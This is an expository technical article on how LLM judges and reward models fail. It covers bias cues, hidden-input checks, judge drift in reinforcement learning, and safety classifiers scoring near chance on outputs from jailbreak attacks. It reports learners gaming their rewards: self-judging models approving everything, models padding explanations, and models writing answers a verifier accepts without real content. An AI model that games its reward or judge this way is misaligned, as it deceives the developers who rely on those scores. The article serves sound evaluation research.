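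BSR has a weakness of its own, because random variation also turns some right verdicts into wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues published the flips in both directions, which makes it possible to work out the net loss of accuracy:

| Judge | Accuracy before | BSR | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 69.1% | 35.2% | 1,087 | 118 | 21.5 |
| Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 66.1% | 42.4% | 1,251 | 352 | 20.0 |
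| Qwen3-8B | 75.8% | 22.2% | 766 | 303 | 10.3 |
| o4-mini | 83.8% | 12.3% | 476 | 273 | 4.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.9% | 10.2% | 384 | 291 | 2.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 83.0% | 11.4% | 288 | 243 | 1.5 |

The first five judges evaluated 4,504 pairs. The last is a reward model, which scores each answer separately, so only nine cues and 3,004 pairs apply to it.

If the cues had no effect, about as many verdicts would flip one way as the other. The imbalance is very large for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It is small but statistically significant for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and much of the 10.2% may be noise. For the Skywork model, it could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.056). However, these totals pool all the cues, so strong effects in opposite directions could partly cancel each other.

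Accuracy on unaltered pairs predicted this sensitivity poorly. Another reward model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, had an accuracy of 83.1%, nearly the same as the Skywork model's, but its BSR was 23.3%, about twice as high.

### Changing the stated author

A tester can also keep an answer unchanged and change who supposedly wrote it. Xu and colleagues put "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of otherwise identical answers. With Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, the GPT-2 label lowered the average score by 0.38 points and the GPT-4 label raised it by only about 0.01. A note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered the score by 1.56 points.

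All seven judges in that paper penalised unfavourable cues more than they rewarded favourable ones. Across seven kinds of unfavourable cue, the average loss ranged from 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 to 0.94 for Qwen3-14B. It's debatable whether all of this is bias, because reviewers' opinions are evidence about an answer and a person might reasonably take them into account. But relying on them is a fault in a judge whose job is to assess the answer itself, particularly if the people being evaluated can write the note.

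A judge's explanations may not show that a label giving an answer's source influenced the verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) sets out a test that labels answers as coming from a human, an LLM, an expert or an unknown source, then records whether the verdict changes and whether the judge's justification mentions the label.

Tests for gender and race bias need a control. JudgeBiasBench adds a sentence about the author's gender or race to the better answer. In the race test, one reward model, Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-RL-RM-RB2, then reversed 55.0% of its correct verdicts. That might be prejudice, but a statement about race is also irrelevant to most questions, and the model may have scored the answer lower for that reason. Adding an equally irrelevant sentence about something else would help to separate the two explanations.

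A judge might favour its own model family's writing even without an author label, because the phrasing is familiar. Changing the label can't detect this, but a tester can look for it by comparing the judge's verdicts on outputs that people have graded alike. If a judge passes 90% of the acceptable answers from its own family and 80% of those from other families, its true positive rate (TPR) depends on the author, and it will favour its own family in a ranking.

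### Hiding part of the input

The tests so far alter one suspected cue at a time. In a *partial-input check*, the tester hides something the judge should need, such as the question or the source document, and checks whether the verdicts stay the same. The tester doesn't have to guess the cue beforehand.

The idea comes from natural-language inference, where a system decides whether a premise implies a hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral toward it. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) argued that the answer should depend on both parts. But *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018) showed that a simple classifier did well when trained on the hypotheses alone. The crowdworkers who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the label, such as adding a purpose clause to make a statement neutral.

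*Dissecting vocabulary biases datasets through statistical testing and automated data augmentation* (2023) reports that on the widely used SNLI dataset, which has three possible labels, accuracy is 69.4% from the hypothesis alone and 88.3% from the premise and hypothesis together. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that the hypothesis alone also helps predict the label in items written by language models. In both cases, surface form can help predict a test set's labels. A similar test for an LLM judge hides part of the judge's input and leaves the judge unchanged.

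*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compares a judge's verdicts with and without the source text. In one example, a user asked for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house, and an assistant replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. When it also saw the passages, it pointed to one that gave a price range.

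Three researchers at the company Hosho tested three judges with and without the source on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark for detecting unsupported claims. Balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the source and 0.775 to 0.795 with it, so Youden's J rose from about 0.15 to between 0.55 and 0.59. The judges were clearly using the source. Their slight ability to tell supported from unsupported claims without it must have come from the wording of the claims or from their own knowledge. In a separate experiment, showing the judge the question neither helped it find errors nor reduced false alarms, so a judge can pass this check for one part of its input and fail it for another.

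Checking whether a judge uses a reference answer requires a slightly different test. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) describes an ideal judge as one that marks answers against the reference it receives. If a judge's verdicts stay the same when the reference is hidden, it may be able to identify the right answers without it. Replacing the reference with one that makes a different answer correct is a more informative test, because a judge that follows the reference will then change its verdict.

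Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, ran partial-input checks on 26 judges that grade answers about images. They blacked out the image, removed the question, or did both. If a judge's score falls from y to ŷ, their measure, Bias-Deviation, is (y − ŷ) / (y − 1), averaged over items, with any rise counted as 0. On their ten-point scale, a fall from 9 to 5 gives 0.5 and a fall to the minimum score of 1 gives 1. They also swapped in unrelated images and questions:

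| Judge | No image | No question | Neither | Unrelated image | Unrelated question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.211 | 0.200 | 0.296 | 1.000 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | 0.680 | 0.589 | 0.917 | 0.959 | 0.987 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.278 | 0.988 | 0.955 | 0.982 |

GPT-5.1 still gave most of its original marks when the question and the image were both removed. It may have inferred the missing question from the answer. Its scores did depend on the question when there was one, because it gave the lowest possible score whenever the question was unrelated to the answer. Its high scores for answers paired with the wrong image are harder to justify.

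Bias-Deviation measures how far scores fall, not how well a judge tells correct answers from incorrect ones. A judge might lower all its scores when the image is removed and still rank the answers correctly, or keep the same average score and lose all ability to rank them. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) therefore measures J, the difference between how often a judge rejects incorrect answers and how often it rejects correct ones, with and without the image. J shrank for nearly every judge when the image was blank. Another measure of discrimination, d′, fell in 40 of 44 combinations of judge and condition, so most of these judges did get useful information from the images.

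Editing the image gives a result that is harder to interpret than removing it. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) points out that if a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that should reverse it, the judge may have ignored the image, or it may have processed the image but failed to detect the edit. A tester can check whether the judge can detect the edited detail by asking about it directly.

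A reward model's success at picking correct math solutions is also easy to overinterpret. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) had a reward model choose the best of 16 solutions to each problem. Average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% when the model saw the problem and 66.1% when it didn't. They conclude that such models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent.

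However, accuracy was 64.4% with no selection at all, so selecting with the reward model had added only 2.1 points, and hiding the problem removed about a fifth of that gain. When there were four solutions to choose from, hiding the problem removed half of the gain. A written solution also tends to repeat much of the problem. The reward model did use the problem, because changing the problem's numbers altered the rewards more than removing the problem did. Hiding most of the solution, leaving only the final answer, changed the rewards most.

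### Criteria that merge into one impression

Many rubrics ask for separate scores on criteria such as correctness and style, partly to stop a single attractive feature from deciding the verdict. This works only if the judge scores the criteria separately and bases its overall verdict on them.

*When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested both conditions on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user queries. Four judges used a five-point scale to compare pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then to give an overall verdict.

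*Schematic adherence* measures how well the five criterion scores predict a judge's overall verdict. It is the larger of the R² values (the share of variance in the overall verdicts explained) from two fitted formulas. One formula is a weighted sum of the scores, and the other also includes their squares and products. The unexplained share was 26.2% for GPT-4o-mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B it was 51.9% with written reasoning and about 60% without, and for DeepSeek-R1-32B it was 70.8% with reasoning and 87.4% to 90.5% without.

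Not all of this unexplained variance reflects flaws in the judges. The prompt told them to decide how much each criterion mattered for the task, so even a judge that followed the rubric perfectly would depart from a single fixed formula. The software also failed to extract some scores and recorded them as ties. This affected between 13% and 17% of scores for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, which could account for part of its poor result. Missing scores can't account for much of QwQ-32B's poor result, because about 60% of its variance was unexplained even in a setting where only 0.8% of scores were missing.

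Feuer and colleagues also found that scores on different criteria were highly correlated, with rank correlations often above 0.93. They take this as a sign that the judges couldn't tell the criteria apart. This problem is separate from low schematic adherence. A judge that copied one general impression into all six scores would have perfect schematic adherence, so a high value doesn't show that a judge applied the criteria separately.

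The correlations could also arise without any fault in the judge, because good answers tend to be good in several ways at once. The models in one of the comparisons ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. The weakest models probably wrote answers that were incorrect, incomplete and badly written, so even a perfect judge would find strong correlations. The judge is also told in the rubric that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness, which strengthens the correlations.

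When the researchers scored some of the criteria in separate runs, the scores changed a great deal, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. This makes it unlikely that the rankings agree only because the judge copies its first score to the later criteria. The result still fits both remaining explanations, since a judge could form the same general impression of an answer in every run.

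Human ratings of the same answers would help decide between them. If people's scores for correctness and style were much less correlated than the judge's, the judge would probably be merging the two. A tester could also damage one quality at a time. For example, repeating a correct paragraph should lower the conciseness score. If the correctness score also falls, the judge isn't keeping the criteria apart.

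## How training can remove a judge's ability to discriminate

Developers also use judges to supply rewards in reinforcement learning. The model in training (the *learner*) writes several outputs for each prompt, the judge scores them, and the trainer adjusts the learner's weights to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. Over thousands of steps, this amounts to a search for anything that raises the score. A J measured before training describes how one judge performs on one collection of outputs, and training can change both the judge and the outputs.

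A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the group's average reward from each output's reward. If four outputs score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the resulting *advantages* are 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5, and the learner moves towards the first two. If all four score 1, every advantage is 0 and the learner gets no signal from that prompt.

A judge can lose its ability to tell classes apart because training changes the judge's weights, or because the learner starts producing outputs that the judge can't separate. A judge can also keep separating the classes but give the learner no useful training signal.

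### Judges whose own weights drift

Drift is most direct when the same model writes and grades responses, which saves developers from running a second model. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) studied this setup in *Soft-SVeRL* with Command R7B, a small language model from Cohere. Each training prompt contained one or more requirements, which another model turned into a checklist. Command R7B then decided which requirements its own responses met. For example, if a prompt asked for three bullet points, a mention of Paris and no use of the word "travel", a response judged to meet two of the three requirements scored 2/3.

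Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes output y, and R(y) the score it gives y. Both depend on the same weights. The average reward is the sum of π(y)R(y) over all outputs, and by the product rule its gradient has two parts:

∇ Σ π(y)R(y) = Σ R(y)∇π(y) + Σ π(y)∇R(y)

The model can therefore raise its reward by writing more of what it already scores highly, or by giving higher scores to what it already writes. Approving more items can raise the reward more than writing better does. Suppose the model meets 60% of checklist items, and as a judge it has a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.7. Its average reward is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.66. Learning to meet every item while judging as before would raise the reward to 0.90, but approving every item would raise it to 1.00 with no improvement in the writing.

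Dash and colleagues call this outcome *always-yes collapse*. They tracked the model's real performance with IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check. Over 400 training steps, IFEval accuracy fell from 73.9% to 55.1%, while the reward the model gave itself rose.

They also suggest that the model is overconfident about the kinds of response it most readily generates. That would make it a poor judge from the start, but a separate run suggests that drift caused most of the harm. With the initial model as a fixed judge, accuracy was almost unchanged after 200 steps, at 73.8%. This run was half as long, so the comparison is loose. A fixed judge can also be useful without being very accurate. GPT-OSS-20B had a TPR of 0.87 and a TNR of 0.72 on single checklist items, and training with it as the judge raised IFEval accuracy to 84.2% after 500 steps.

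The remedy is to train the model as a judge while training it as a writer. It has three parts:

- "Gold" examples come with known labels for each checklist item.
- "Replay" examples come from the model's own recent responses. The model votes on each item several times, and the trainer keeps the label only if at least 75% or at most 37.5% of the votes are yes.
- A penalty discourages yes votes on items from responses that didn't pass the whole checklist.

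With all three parts and eight votes per item, IFEval accuracy reached 77.0% after 100 steps. With three votes, a stronger penalty and no replay examples, it reached 74.8%. An overly strong penalty probably suppresses correct approvals, because a response that fails one item may well meet the others. The standard error of one IFEval score is nearly two points, so the value of each part is uncertain. These runs were only a quarter as long as the one that collapsed, so they don't show whether the remedy would hold for 400 steps.

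Of the three parts, only the gold examples bring in outside information. The other two, the replay items and the penalty, work only while the judge can still mark items as unmet. If the judge came to approve everything, it would label every replay item as met, and the penalty would never apply because every response would have passed its checklist.

A separate judge trained on trusted labels can also drift. In *ProofVerifier*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to analyse a mathematical proof and then declare it valid or invalid, rewarding them whenever the verdict matched the label. A random verdict earns this reward about half the time. Early in training, the models tended to accept proofs, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to locate an error.

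GRPO's usual weighting divides each response's update by its length. If an acceptance has 200 tokens and a rejection has 2,000, each token of a rewarded acceptance gets ten times the weight of a token in a rewarded rejection, so training reinforces brief approvals. Weighting every token equally led to long, repetitive analyses. Yang and colleagues mixed the two weightings and withheld the reward from analyses that a second model found incoherent. Their largest judge's accuracy on a human-labelled test set rose from 72.5% to 82.4%.

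Judges that give graded scores can drift to the middle of the scale instead. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained one model to write programs and score them in pairs. Test cases determined whether a program was correct, so the model couldn't raise its writing reward by approving more programs. Its judging reward depended on the distance between its score v (from 0 to 1) and the truth y (1 for a correct program, 0 for an incorrect one). Under a plain reward of 1 − |v − y|, the judge learns to give every program a middle score such as 0.5, which Singh and colleagues call the "safe bet" collapse.

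They explain that a middle score minimises the risk of being very wrong. But it doesn't raise the average reward. If a judge assigns equal probability to a program being right or wrong, its expected reward is 0.5 whatever score it gives, so the plain reward gives it no incentive to move away from the middle. Their *sparsity threshold* gives no reward unless v is within 0.2 of y. A score of 0.5 then always gets 0, while a score of 1 gets the full reward whenever the program is correct.

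Even with the threshold, a judge that gave every program a 1 would get the full reward for each correct program. It would therefore do well wherever correct programs are common, just as a judge that passes everything can have high accuracy.

The threshold does not prevent a second collapse, which Singh and colleagues call the "empty solution loop". If the judge also trains on pairs in which both programs are incorrect, the model may drift towards writing empty or trivially wrong programs, because these are easy to mark as wrong and so earn a high judging reward. The judge's accuracy would look excellent because its verdicts would be correct. To prevent the loop, the trainer uses only pairs with at least one correct program. However, correct programs then make up at least half of the judge's training material, which makes a constant high score more rewarding.

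The finished model could still discriminate. It solved 53.9% of the problems in LiveCodeBench v5, a programming benchmark, by comparing 16 of its own solutions in pairs. A version trained to score solutions one at a time solved 47.4%.

### Learners that move beyond a fixed judge

Freezing the judge's weights prevents drift, but J can still fall if the outputs change, as it did for the judge that passed only long answers. If a judge makes errors at the same rate on every output in a class, the average reward is TPR for an acceptable output and 1 − TNR for an unacceptable one. The difference is J, so training with any positive J moves the learner in the right direction, even if slowly. But real judges make more errors on some outputs than on others, and training moves the learner toward unacceptable outputs that the judge tends to pass.

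Suppose a judge passes 95% of right answers and fails 90% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.85. Suppose also that one wrong answer in 10,000 is of a kind the judge always passes. A calibration set would probably contain none of these. Because the judge always passes them, they get a higher average reward than right answers, so training makes them more common. If they grow to 80% of wrong answers, TNR falls to 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 and J to 0.13.

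In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) added selected errors of this sort to the reward for a fairly simple task. Depending on the pattern of errors, the learner improved more slowly, stopped improving or collapsed. Neither the overall error rate nor J predicted the outcome well.

The same problem appeared in mathematics training without anyone deliberately introducing it. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studied *verifiers*, which compare a learner's final answer with a known correct one. When verifiers built from hand-written rules accepted an answer, they were right more than 99% of the time, but they rejected many correct answers in unfamiliar formats. The researchers therefore used a small language model to recheck the rejected answers.

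Fine-tuning made this judge more accurate on a fixed test set, raising its average precision from 0.68 to 0.73 and its true positive rate from 0.49 to 0.62. The judge then provided the reward for training Qwen2.5-7B, and at each checkpoint GPT-4o independently graded the model's responses to 1,000 training problems. After about 450 iterations, the training reward rose sharply and diverged from GPT-4o's grades, which later fell steeply. The model had learned to produce outputs that the judge accepted even though they contained no real answer.

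GPT-4o is also a learned judge, and it may be less accurate on such strange answers than on ordinary ones, where it agreed closely with people (a kappa of 0.93). But the learner's benchmark accuracy collapsed too, so the conclusion doesn't depend on GPT-4o. The fine-tuned judge did better than the original on the fixed test set but was worse for training. The learner's best average across six benchmarks was 55.6% with the fine-tuned judge, 57.3% with the original and 55.0% with rules alone.

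Huang and colleagues then tested a range of judges on 13 kinds of deceptive answer. They highlight six kinds. The fine-tuned judge accepted deceptive answers more often than the original judge in five of these, and about half as often in the sixth. The original judge accepted between 5% and 26% of the deceptive answers of these six kinds, yet no learner had exploited it in training. The researchers suspect that their learners weren't strong enough to find these weaknesses. If so, the original judge's training reward might not match GPT-4o's as closely with a stronger learner.

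One recommendation is to use judges that output a verdict directly, without written reasoning that a deceptive answer can steer. One such judge, xVerify-3B, accepted at most 1.1% of the deceptive answers in the highlighted categories, and its training reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout a full run. These results are encouraging, but xVerify-3B is twice the size of the fine-tuned judge and was trained differently, so its resistance may not come from leaving out the reasoning.

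In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built a task in which a program computes the true reward exactly. A set of rules decides whether an AI agent may take an action, based on ten features of the situation, such as the tool, the user's role and any earlier violations. There are only 124,416 possible situations, so the program can work out which features settle each decision. The learner, a model with 4 billion parameters, had to explain each decision by naming the features that settled it. The true reward is essentially the F1 score of the features the model names.

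The learner trained on flawed rewards for 150 steps while the exact verifier scored every output. One flawed reward, a recall-only proxy, rewarded naming the deciding features and did not penalize naming irrelevant ones. On 96 held-out cases, the proxy finished at 0.974 and the true reward at 0.692. The learner had padded its explanations, and the average number of features it named rose from 6.1 to 7.4 during training.

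The true reward had started at 0.731, so it fell only slightly. Two runs trained on the exact reward reached an average of 0.871, so the larger loss was the missed improvement. Part of the final gap probably existed before training, because a formula that ignores irrelevant features gives padded explanations too high a score.

Some flawed rewards did not cause this harm. When the researchers deleted one rule from the verifier's copy of the policy, the verifier understated the true reward by more than 0.3, but the learner still reached 0.875 and 0.840 in two runs. GRPO-style training uses differences in reward within a group, so a verifier's scores can be too high or too low overall as long as it mostly ranks explanations correctly. Arunkumar and colleagues therefore recommend measuring a verifier's *selection error* before training. This is how often it scores the worse of two explanations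 higher, with ties counted as half. They also recommend checking whether the verifier overrates or underrates on average, because verifiers that overrated did more damage at the same selection error.

The recall-only proxy is a formula, so this experiment is only indirect evidence about learned judges. In the one run that used a language model (Claude Haiku) to identify the named features, selection error was 0.090 and the learner reached 0.865, about as good as with the exact reward. The amount of damage also varied widely. Another proxy rewarded explanations whose features were enough to fix the decision, a test the learner can always pass by naming every feature. It lowered true reward by 0.218 in the original experiment, but by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten runs with different software and settings.

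*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a learner whose reward came from an evaluator's answers to questions about its solutions. Late in training, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Giving the evaluator the true answers for 10% or even 1% of the prompts stabilised training, so a small amount of ground truth may prevent this kind of failure.

### Judges that separate the classes but teach nothing

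The best-developed theory of this problem comes from the *generative adversarial network* (GAN) of Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Networks*. A generator turns random numbers into samples, such as images, and a discriminator estimates the probability D(x) that sample x is real. The discriminator's training maximises

E_real[log D(x)] + E_generated[log(1 − D(x))]

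where E is an average over real or generated samples. The generator's training minimises the second term, which falls as the discriminator gives generated samples a higher probability of being real.

Weng (2019), in *From GAN to WGAN*, derives the best possible discriminator step by step. Let p be the density of real samples at x and q the density of generated ones. The discriminator's objective at x is

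f(D) = p log D + q log(1 − D)

and its slope is p/D − q/(1 − D). Setting the slope to 0 gives p(1 − D) = qD, so

D* = p / (p + q)

The slope falls as D rises, so this is a maximum. If real samples are three times as dense as generated ones at x, D* is 0.75. This is the probability that a sample at x is real when half of all samples are real.

D* is one half wherever p and q are equal, so if the two distributions match everywhere, the best discriminator outputs one half for every sample, and its J is 0 and its AUC is 0.5. This discriminator has no defect, because nothing in the samples distinguishes the sources. However, a broken discriminator may also output one half, so evaluators who use a discriminator to score realism can't conclude from that output alone that the samples are realistic.

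If p and q don't overlap, D* is 1 on every real sample and 0 on every generated one, so J is 1. The generator may still learn nothing, because it learns from how D changes when a generated sample changes slightly. If D gives all the neighbouring samples the same score, marking them all as fake, it is flat there and provides no direction for improvement.

Weng explains why this is likely with images. A generator that turns 100 random numbers into a 64 × 64 pixel image can produce only a thin slice of all possible images. Real photographs also occupy a thin slice, and two such slices hardly ever overlap. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) proved that the generator's gradient vanishes as the discriminator approaches perfection. They also froze partly trained generators and trained new discriminators against them. Within 4,000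 iterations, the generator's gradient had shrunk by up to five orders of magnitude.

Part of the problem is the choice of loss. If the generator minimises log(1 − D), where D = 1 / (1 + e^(−a)) and a is the discriminator's raw score, the slope of the loss with respect to a is −D. When D is 0.001, this shrinks the generator's gradient a thousandfold. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed minimising −log D instead, which has a slope of −(1 − D), or −0.999 at the same point. According to *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), this eases the vanishing gradient but contributes to unstable, oscillating training.

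Weakening the discriminator doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Li, Madry and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics*, analysed a model simple enough to follow by hand. Real samples come from two overlapping Gaussians on the number line, and the generator has to find their centres. The discriminator outputs 1 inside two intervals and 0 outside them. Its objective is, up to a constant, the area under p − q within those intervals, where p is the density of the real samples and q is the density of the generated ones.

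In ordinary training, the ends of each interval move in small steps that increase this area. If q is greater than p throughout an interval, its area is negative, so each step narrows the interval until its width is zero, even if a much better position exists elsewhere. Li and colleagues call this *discriminator collapse*.

An interval of zero width contributes nothing to the generator's gradient, and the paper states that it can never reopen. When both intervals have closed, for example, the generator gets no gradient and stops moving, so q stays greater than p at both points and the intervals stay closed.

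The generator provably converged from essentially any start when the discriminator always took its best position, but it often failed to converge in simulations when the discriminator moved in small steps. No discriminator can be perfect in this model because bell curves overlap everywhere. That is why the best discriminator helps the generator here but can stall it when the distributions don't overlap.

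Once both intervals have closed, the discriminator outputs 0 for every sample. Like the always-yes judge, it has lost its ability to discriminate through changes in its own parameters. The judge was rewarded for approving, but the discriminator's objective rewarded separation throughout, and small steps still led it to a constant output.

Reinforcement learning can also stall under an accurate judge, for a different reason. The trainer uses only the judge's scores, not their gradient, so the scores within a group must differ for the learner to improve. One of Arunkumar and colleagues' verifiers checked only whether the learner stated the right decision, and soon every output stated it. All rewards in a group were then 1, so all advantages were 0. The learner got no signal on 137 of the 150 steps, and its true reward finished at 0.714. The verifier scored the decisions correctly but couldn't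 distinguish faithful explanations from unfaithful ones, and its selection error was 0.504.

Equal rewards can occur even when the judge works correctly. If a learner is right with probability s, a perfect judge gives all G outputs in a group the same reward with probability s^G + (1 − s)^G. For groups of eight, that is under 1% when s is 0.5 and about 66% when s is 0.95. Even the exact verifier produced 11 and 24 steps without a signal in its two original runs, and 85 out of 150 on an easier set of real policies. Some trainers discard groups with equal rewards and sample others, which saves computation but can't help if the judge doesn't measure the quality that still needs to improve.

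### What the training logs reveal

The training reward can be high in all of these cases, so telling them apart requires other measurements:

| Logged quantity | Judge drifts | Learner exploits a fixed judge | Judge gives no usable signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| J on a fixed labelled set | falls towards 0 | unchanged | unchanged |
| J on newly labelled current outputs | falls | falls | high, or undefined if only one class is left |
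| Current judge's score minus a frozen copy's, on the same outputs | moves away from 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Training reward and an independent score | move apart | move apart | reward is flat; independent score stalls or drifts |
| Share of groups with equal rewards | rises as verdicts become constant | may rise as the reward nears its maximum | high |

The last column describes reinforcement learning with a fixed judge. In a GAN, the corresponding sign is a generator gradient that shrinks towards 0 while the discriminator's output, D, stays near 1 on real samples and near 0 on generated ones. If D is the same constant on both, either the discriminator has collapsed or the real and generated samples no longer differ.

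Scoring new outputs with a frozen copy of the original judge separates two failures that otherwise produce the same reward curves. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) makes this comparison for image generators that judge their own pictures. Suppose the average reward rises from 0.66 to 0.95. If the frozen copy gives the new outputs 0.67, the judge being trained has become more generous. If the frozen copy also gives them 0.95, the outputs have changed, and only an independent score can show whether they are better.

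When a judge drifts towards a safe middle score, the spread of its scores shrinks. In the empty-solution loop, the judge's accuracy rises while the share of correct solutions falls, so a developer who logs only accuracy would see an improvement.

Simple statistics about the outputs can help too, but only if they measure what the learner is exploiting. In Arunkumar and colleagues' experiment, outputs named more features under the proxies that rewarded padding, but word counts looked normal. Warning signs can also appear late. Yang and colleagues saw repeated phrases and abrupt, unexplained verdicts in their judges' analyses, often only about five to ten training steps before severe degradation, so a check every 50 steps could easily miss them.

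## Judges that fail on material unlike their validation data

Training can push a learner's outputs beyond what a judge handles well. The same problem can arise without training when testers validate a judge on one set of outputs and then use it on another, such as outputs from a different model, for different prompts or on a different subject.

This matters because a TPR is an average over kinds of item. If w_k is the share of positive items that belong to kind k, and TPR_k is the judge's TPR on that kind, then

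TPR = Σ w_k × TPR_k

TNR is the same sort of average over the negative items. J stays the same when the proportion of positive items changes, but not when the kinds of item within a class change.

A safety judge, with "harmful" as the positive class, might catch 90% of harmful outputs. It correctly clears 99% of plain refusals but only 40% of hollow answers, which sound like compliance but contain nothing harmful. If the harmless outputs in the calibration set are 90% refusals and 10% hollow answers, TNR is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.93 and J is 0.83. The tester then evaluates a model that rarely refuses outright, and its harmless outputs are 30% refusals and 70% hollow answers. TNR falls to 0.58 and J to 0.48, although the judge's accuracy on each kind of output hasn't changed.

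A tester who had measured the judge's accuracy on each kind of response could recompute its average accuracy for a new model's mix of responses without new labels. This works only if the judge handles the new model's refusals as well as it handled the old ones, and if the tester has divided the responses into the right kinds.

### Early tests on unusual outputs

Safety evaluations are especially exposed to this problem because they are designed to provoke unusual outputs. In *red teaming*, testers attack a model to get harmful output, and a judge labels each attack as a success or failure. The share of attacks labeled successful is the *attack success rate* (ASR).

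Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a red-teaming benchmark, argued that a classifier should have to pass a test on unusual outputs before anyone uses it to compute ASR. They built three sets. One contains outputs that begin with a refusal and then comply anyway. Another contains random harmless text, and the last contains harmful text that answers a different request, which shouldn't count as a success. Each set has only one correct verdict, so accuracy is a TPR on the first set and a TNR on the other two:

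| Classifier | Refusal, then compliance (TPR) | Random harmless text (TNR) | Harm unrelated to the request (TNR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench's search for refusal phrases | 45.2% | 28.2% | 35.2% |
| GPTFuzz | 68.9% | 96.3% | 35.2% |
| Llama Guard | 50.8% | 99.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4 with a judging prompt | 89.0% | 100.0% | 78.7% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 95.7% | 98.0% | 93.4% |

Llama Guard flagged almost none of the random text, but it missed about half of the outputs that opened with a refusal. GPTFuzz's labels matched human labels on 75% of ordinary outputs, but it classified nearly two-thirds of the unrelated harmful texts as successes.

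HarmBench's own classifier, a version of Llama 2 13B trained on GPT-4's verdicts, did best overall and also agreed with people on 93.2% of ordinary outputs. Its training material came from applying hand-written templates to the benchmark's own requests, so some of its lead may come from familiarity with similar material. The three sets also cover only the kinds of unusual cases that their designers anticipated.

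### Human labels on attacked models

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests the HarmBench classifier and three other safety judges, Aegis-Guard, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, on outputs from real attacks. The researchers took 100 of HarmBench's requests and used five attacks on four open-weight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters:

- Direct prompting sends the request unaltered, several times.
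- GCG adds a string of characters that a search procedure has optimised.
- GCG-REINFORCE does the same but uses a judge's scores to guide the search.
- PAIR has another language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- Best-of-N (BoN) sends up to 10,000 slightly altered copies.

People rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. By the paper's counts, 1,437 were harmful and 5,205 harmless, though its percentages for the two classes appear to be swapped.

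For the main comparison, the researchers balanced the data within each of the 20 model-attack pairs so that half the outputs in each were harmful, which left 2,746 outputs. Otherwise, a judge could look accurate just by recognising the style of an attack whose outputs are mostly harmful. Balancing also makes accuracy equal to balanced accuracy, so random guessing would score 50%.

The judges' accuracy averaged 57% according to the text and 53% according to one caption, which puts J at roughly 0.1. The paper considers three changes that could explain this. *Attack shift* means attacks distort the outputs, *model shift* means each model has its own way of writing, and *data shift* means some subjects are harder to judge than others. For example, propaganda may be harder to judge than explicit violence. Accuracy varied with all three and was slightly lower on the smaller models' outputs.

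The shifts also seem to interact. On directly prompted outputs, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama-3.1-8B and 58% for the larger Gemma model. An average pair has about 137 balanced outputs, so a gap that big would arise by chance about one time in thirty, and this example was chosen from many possible comparisons. The interaction is plausible, but this one example isn't enough to establish it.

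A badly placed threshold can't explain the low accuracy, because AUC doesn't depend on the threshold and was also low. For JailJudge on Llama-3.1-8B's outputs, AUC ranged from 0.48 under GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 under GCG. The standard error at this sample size is about 0.05, so 0.48 is consistent with guessing and 0.64 is probably a little better. The other judges' ROC curves were also often close to the chance diagonal, although Qwen-3-32B's outputs tended to be easier to classify.

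These figures cover only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had flagged as harmful, because the researchers limited human rating to those outputs to save labelling effort. This filter removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually classify correctly. In the example with hollow answers, removing every refusal would cut TNR from 0.93 to 0.40 and J from 0.83 to 0.30 without any change in the judge. StrongREJECT had already misclassified all the harmless outputs that remained, so other judges were likely to misclassify them too. This selection makes the contrast with HarmBench's 93.2% agreement less stark than it looks.

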